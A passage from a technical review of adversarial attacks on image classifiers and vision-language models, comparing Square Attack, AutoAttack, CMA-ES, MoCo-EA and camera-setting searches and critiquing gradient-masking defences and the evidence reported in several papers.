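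*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a search restricted to the wrong perturbations. The paper tests attacks with an L2 limit of 2.5 on a digit classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. SignHunter, a black-box attack, left the classifier's accuracy at 94.9%, while the paper's own attack cut it to 2.4%. SignHunter spreads the permitted distortion evenly, so each of the 784 pixels changes by only 2.5/√784 = 0.089, well within the range the classifier had learned to resist.

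A search against a commercial service may also fail because the service detects a long run of similar queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) cites several such detection methods.

### Gradient masking

Some defences stop gradient attacks without removing the errors those attacks would find. This is called gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as a local gradient that does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial images.

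Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten can reduce the gradient of its loss to zero. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is 4 higher, giving it a probability of 0.982. After the multiplication, the lead is 40 and the probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that probability to exactly 1, so the cross-entropy loss and its gradient both become zero. But the classifier still gives every image the same label as before, so it has the same adversarial images.

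Rounding the input has a similar effect. If a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before classification, a pixel at 0.28 becomes 0.2. A tiny change to the pixel leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. But a change of 8/255, a common limit in robustness tests, raises the pixel to 0.311, which rounds to 0.4. The defence has enlarged a change of 0.031 to 0.2, and the gradient doesn't reflect this.

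Athalye and colleagues sort defences that cause gradient masking by design into three kinds. Some make the gradient nonexistent or wrong, as rounding does. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed once is unreliable. The rest pass the image through so many computational steps that the gradient becomes vanishingly small or extremely large. Their adapted attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on these effects and partly defeated the seventh.

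They also list warning signs. One is that a black-box attack does better than an attack with access to the weights. This suggests that the gradient is misleading, since the attacker with the weights has strictly more information. Other signs are that random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none, or that an attack fails even with unlimited distortion. These signs can reveal masking, but their absence doesn't rule it out. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to using the checklist as a sufficient test.

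A search that only compares query results can get past many of these defences, because it tests actual changes instead of following gradients. But if the multiplied classifier returns a probability of exactly 1 for every candidate, CMA-ES can't rank them. It needs the logits, or probabilities with enough decimal places to tell the candidates apart.

### Square Attack and AutoAttack

To test robustness without gradients, researchers use Square Attack most often, rather than CMA-ES. Square Attack, described earlier, adds random squares to a striped pattern and keeps each one that improves the loss. Within each new square, the change to each colour channel is either +ε or −ε. On a 224 × 224 photograph with 10,000 queries, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink on a fixed schedule to about three.

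Andriushchenko and colleagues tested which parts of this method matter by attacking ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05. The table's first column describes the pixels that change in one round. Every version started with stripes and succeeded on every image.

| Pixels changed | Direction of change | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random for each value | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Same within each colour | 339 | 53 |
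| Square | Random for each value | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Same within each colour | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same within each colour | 73 | 11 |

The published CMA-ES attack on the same type of network averaged 270 queries, with a median of 143. Square Attack needs more queries on average than CMA-ES when it changes scattered pixels instead of compact blocks, so its acceptance rule alone doesn't explain its lead. The gain comes mostly from the blocks, which suit networks that apply small filters across an image.

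In 2020, Croce and Hein combined Square Attack with three gradient attacks in a suite called AutoAttack. Two of the gradient attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the closest point on the decision boundary. Square Attack can make up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, and the tester has no settings to tune.

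Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks without random components. In 48 cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and in 13 of those the difference was more than 10 percentage points. The table gives the accuracy of five of these networks after each attack. The letters stand for different defences.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
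|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (CIFAR-10) | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Q (CIFAR-10) | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| R (CIFAR-10) | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| S (ImageNet) | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| T (digits) | 98.4% | 95.3% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

On network P, the gradient-free Square Attack did better than all three gradient-based attacks, which is the warning sign described above. FAB did not fool the network on any image. On network Q, the vanishing cross-entropy gradient made one version of Auto-PGD almost useless, and Square Attack would have exposed the problem on its own.

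A tester who used only Square Attack would have measured R's robust accuracy as 71.4%, when the true figure is at most 0.3%. Square Attack also overstated the robustness of S by 19 points. The search is also weak against random defences, because a lucky draw can look like a real improvement. Even when Croce and Hein averaged 20 outputs for each comparison, Square Attack left accuracy at 78.6% on one such defence, compared with 48.8% for Auto-PGD.

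AutoAttack remains a standard test of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used it to score more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and runs all four of its attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops one of them, FAB, as too weak to matter for its networks but keeps Square Attack. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses Square Attack as a separate check on a training method that makes gradient attacks harder.

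### What CMA-ES could add

There is little evidence that CMA-ES would find errors that Square Attack misses in a standard test with an L∞ limit. Adding CMA-ES to AutoAttack and counting the images that only CMA-ES breaks would test this, but Croce and Hein did not do so. In the talk *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*, Royer (2026) said that the field has somewhat disregarded general derivative-free methods because they scale poorly. In the slides, Royer also identifies randomisation and the use of structure as the main patterns in attacks that do scale, and Square Attack uses both.

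The case for CMA-ES is stronger when the tester wants the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. Square Attack uses nearly all of the permitted distortion by design, so its successes give only a loose upper bound on that size. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), Square Attack fooled a digit classifier on all 100 images with a mean L2 norm of 9.76, while a general gradient-free optimiser matched that success rate with a mean of 4.68. That optimiser averaged 1,247 rounds of ten candidates, about 14 times as many queries as Square Attack's 887. The optimiser was not CMA-ES, but DACES found adversarial images much closer to the originals than rival label-only attacks did on one adversarially trained network.

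Another reason to use evolution, according to Dong and colleagues, is that a population can preserve several different attacks and so expose different weaknesses. This applies less to ordinary CMA-ES because it samples around a single mean.

### MoCo-EA and the role of gradients

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, try to improve the way a genetic algorithm combines two perturbations. The usual method takes each pixel's change from one parent or the other at random, which can destroy a pattern that works only as a whole. MoCo-EA draws a curve between the parents:

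B(t) = (1 − t)²δ₁ + 2t(1 − t)δ_c + t²δ₂

Here t runs from 0 to 1, δ₁ and δ₂ are the parents, and δ_c is a control point that bends the curve. The control point starts halfway between the parents. The program then moves it in five gradient steps to raise the loss for the correct label at three points on the curve. Finally, it picks one child from each half of the curve.

The path optimisation therefore uses gradients, so the attacker needs the model's weights. The baseline was a standard genetic algorithm without gradients. Both methods used a population of 30 and attacked a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer for ImageNet. The query averages below include failed attacks and count only forward passes through the network.

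| Images and norm | Baseline success | MoCo-EA success | Baseline queries | MoCo-EA queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 93.3% | 100% | 12,329 | 628 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 6.7% | 100% | 28,052 | 513 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 83.3% | 100% | 16,446 | 375 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 13.3% | 100% | 26,103 | 375 |

The success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 images per test. More importantly, only one of the two methods had access to gradients. The query counts also leave out the equivalent of 225 backward passes in each full MoCo-EA generation. For comparison, 40 steps of projected gradient descent take about 40 forward and 40 backward passes.

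Kim and colleagues credit the curve, arguing that successful perturbations are connected by paths along which the attack keeps working. But the attack stops at its first success, so the parents it combines have not yet fooled the classifier. In their ImageNet test, every point on a straight line between two successful perturbations of the same image also fooled the classifier under the L∞ and L2 norms. The curve made a large difference only when one path had to work for two images. A baseline that took the same number of gradient steps without a curve would show whether the curve helps the attack.

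The comparison with gradient attacks is closer. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, MoCo-EA fooled 40.5% of the 8,703 images that the network had labelled correctly, against 40.3% for AutoAttack and 39.6% for projected gradient descent. Croce and Hein had already tested what appears to be the same network, also with 87.03% accuracy, under the same perturbation limit of 8/255. Their AutoAttack run cut its accuracy to 49.25%, so it fooled 43.4% of the correctly labelled images. MoCo-EA's narrow lead therefore seems to depend on a weak run of AutoAttack.

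Kim and colleagues also tested the rounding defence described above on CIFAR-10. MoCo-EA succeeded on 53.8% of images, projected gradient descent on 13.5% and AutoAttack on none. The AutoAttack result is hard to believe, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients. Even projected gradient descent succeeded on some images, although with a gradient of zero it can do little more than test its random starting noise.

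A zero gradient should disable MoCo-EA's path optimisation too. The control point would stay halfway between the parents, making the curve a straight line. If the program computed the gradient through the rounding in the ordinary way, MoCo-EA's success came from mixing, mutation and selection. That would support using evolutionary search against masking, but not using optimised curves. Kim and colleagues did not include the ordinary genetic algorithm in this test, or a standard remedy from Athalye and colleagues that keeps the rounding when it runs the network but ignores it when it computes the gradient.

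### Searching camera positions instead of pixels

CMA-ES is easier to justify when the variables are few and have a physical meaning. *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses it to look for errors on images like those a network was trained on. An earlier version, *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021), describes the experiments in detail.

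They trained networks on half a million computer-generated pictures of objects, with camera and lighting settings drawn evenly from known ranges. Ten numbers describe the camera, including its position, direction and field of view, and 11 describe each light. Their method, CMA-Search, starts from the settings of a correctly classified picture. It samples new settings, renders a picture for each, and moves towards the settings for which the network gives the correct class a lower probability. It stops when the network misclassifies a picture or after 15 generations.

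The objective is the correct class's probability alone, with no β or pixel distortion term. A slight camera movement shifts every edge in the picture, so the L2 norm can be large although a viewer hardly notices the change, as with the pen stroke that moved by one pixel. Instead of a penalty, the search is limited to settings within the training ranges, and Madan and colleagues measure the change as a percentage of the range of camera or light settings.

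Each success rate in the table comes from ten repeats with 20 starting pictures. The first two networks are designed to be less sensitive to shifts, and DeiT is a vision transformer designed to learn from less data.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Fooled by camera changes | Mean camera change | Fooled by lighting changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.3% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.2% | 25% |
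| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.8% | 42% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.3% | 51% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 1.3% | 65% |

The less accurate networks were generally easier to fool. A network that mislabels 42% of ordinary test pictures probably has errors close to many of the pictures it gets right, so the high success rates partly reflect its low accuracy. The small size of the changes is more informative. Madan and colleagues found that gradient descent through the renderer worked poorly with so few variables, but they did not compare CMA-Search with random sampling of nearby settings.

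A simpler experiment avoids the problem of low accuracy. The networks had to separate two groups of points, one with every coordinate between −10 and 10 and the other between 20 and 40. They scored above 99% on random test points, but CMA-Search found an error near almost every point it started from, unless the training set was very large. For points with 500 coordinates, even 10 million training points weren't enough to prevent this. Adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 points did not lower the search's success rate. A classifier can therefore score well on random test data and still make errors that a directed search finds easily.

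Madan and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet photographs, using a network that generates the view from a slightly different position. They can't be sure that the generated pictures belong to the training distribution, and they left out blurred ones.

### Vision-language models

These new views, which the search found without using gradients, also fooled CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with written descriptions. However, Madan and colleagues' 2021 paper shows only individual examples for CLIP and does not give a success rate.

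*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests newer vision-language models more broadly. Its method, CoEvoAttack, is designed to make a model mistake one object for another in several tasks at once, including writing a caption and locating the object. It maintains a population of perturbations, all confined to a box around the object. It also evolves a set of numerical text representations close to the object's true category. The method pushes the model's internal representation of the object away from these text representations and towards the target category.

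Lin and colleagues report higher average success than existing targeted attacks across four tasks on Florence-2, OFA and UnifiedIO-2. Their method also uses gradient steps to produce each perturbation, and its objective uses the model's internal representations. It therefore can't test a model available only through its outputs or provide an independent check for gradient masking.

Lin and colleagues also prove that a population is more likely than a single gradient search to reach a strong attack. The same argument applies to running an ordinary gradient attack from several random starting points. To show what evolution contributes, an experiment would have to compare evolutionary search with those restarts on the same computing budget.
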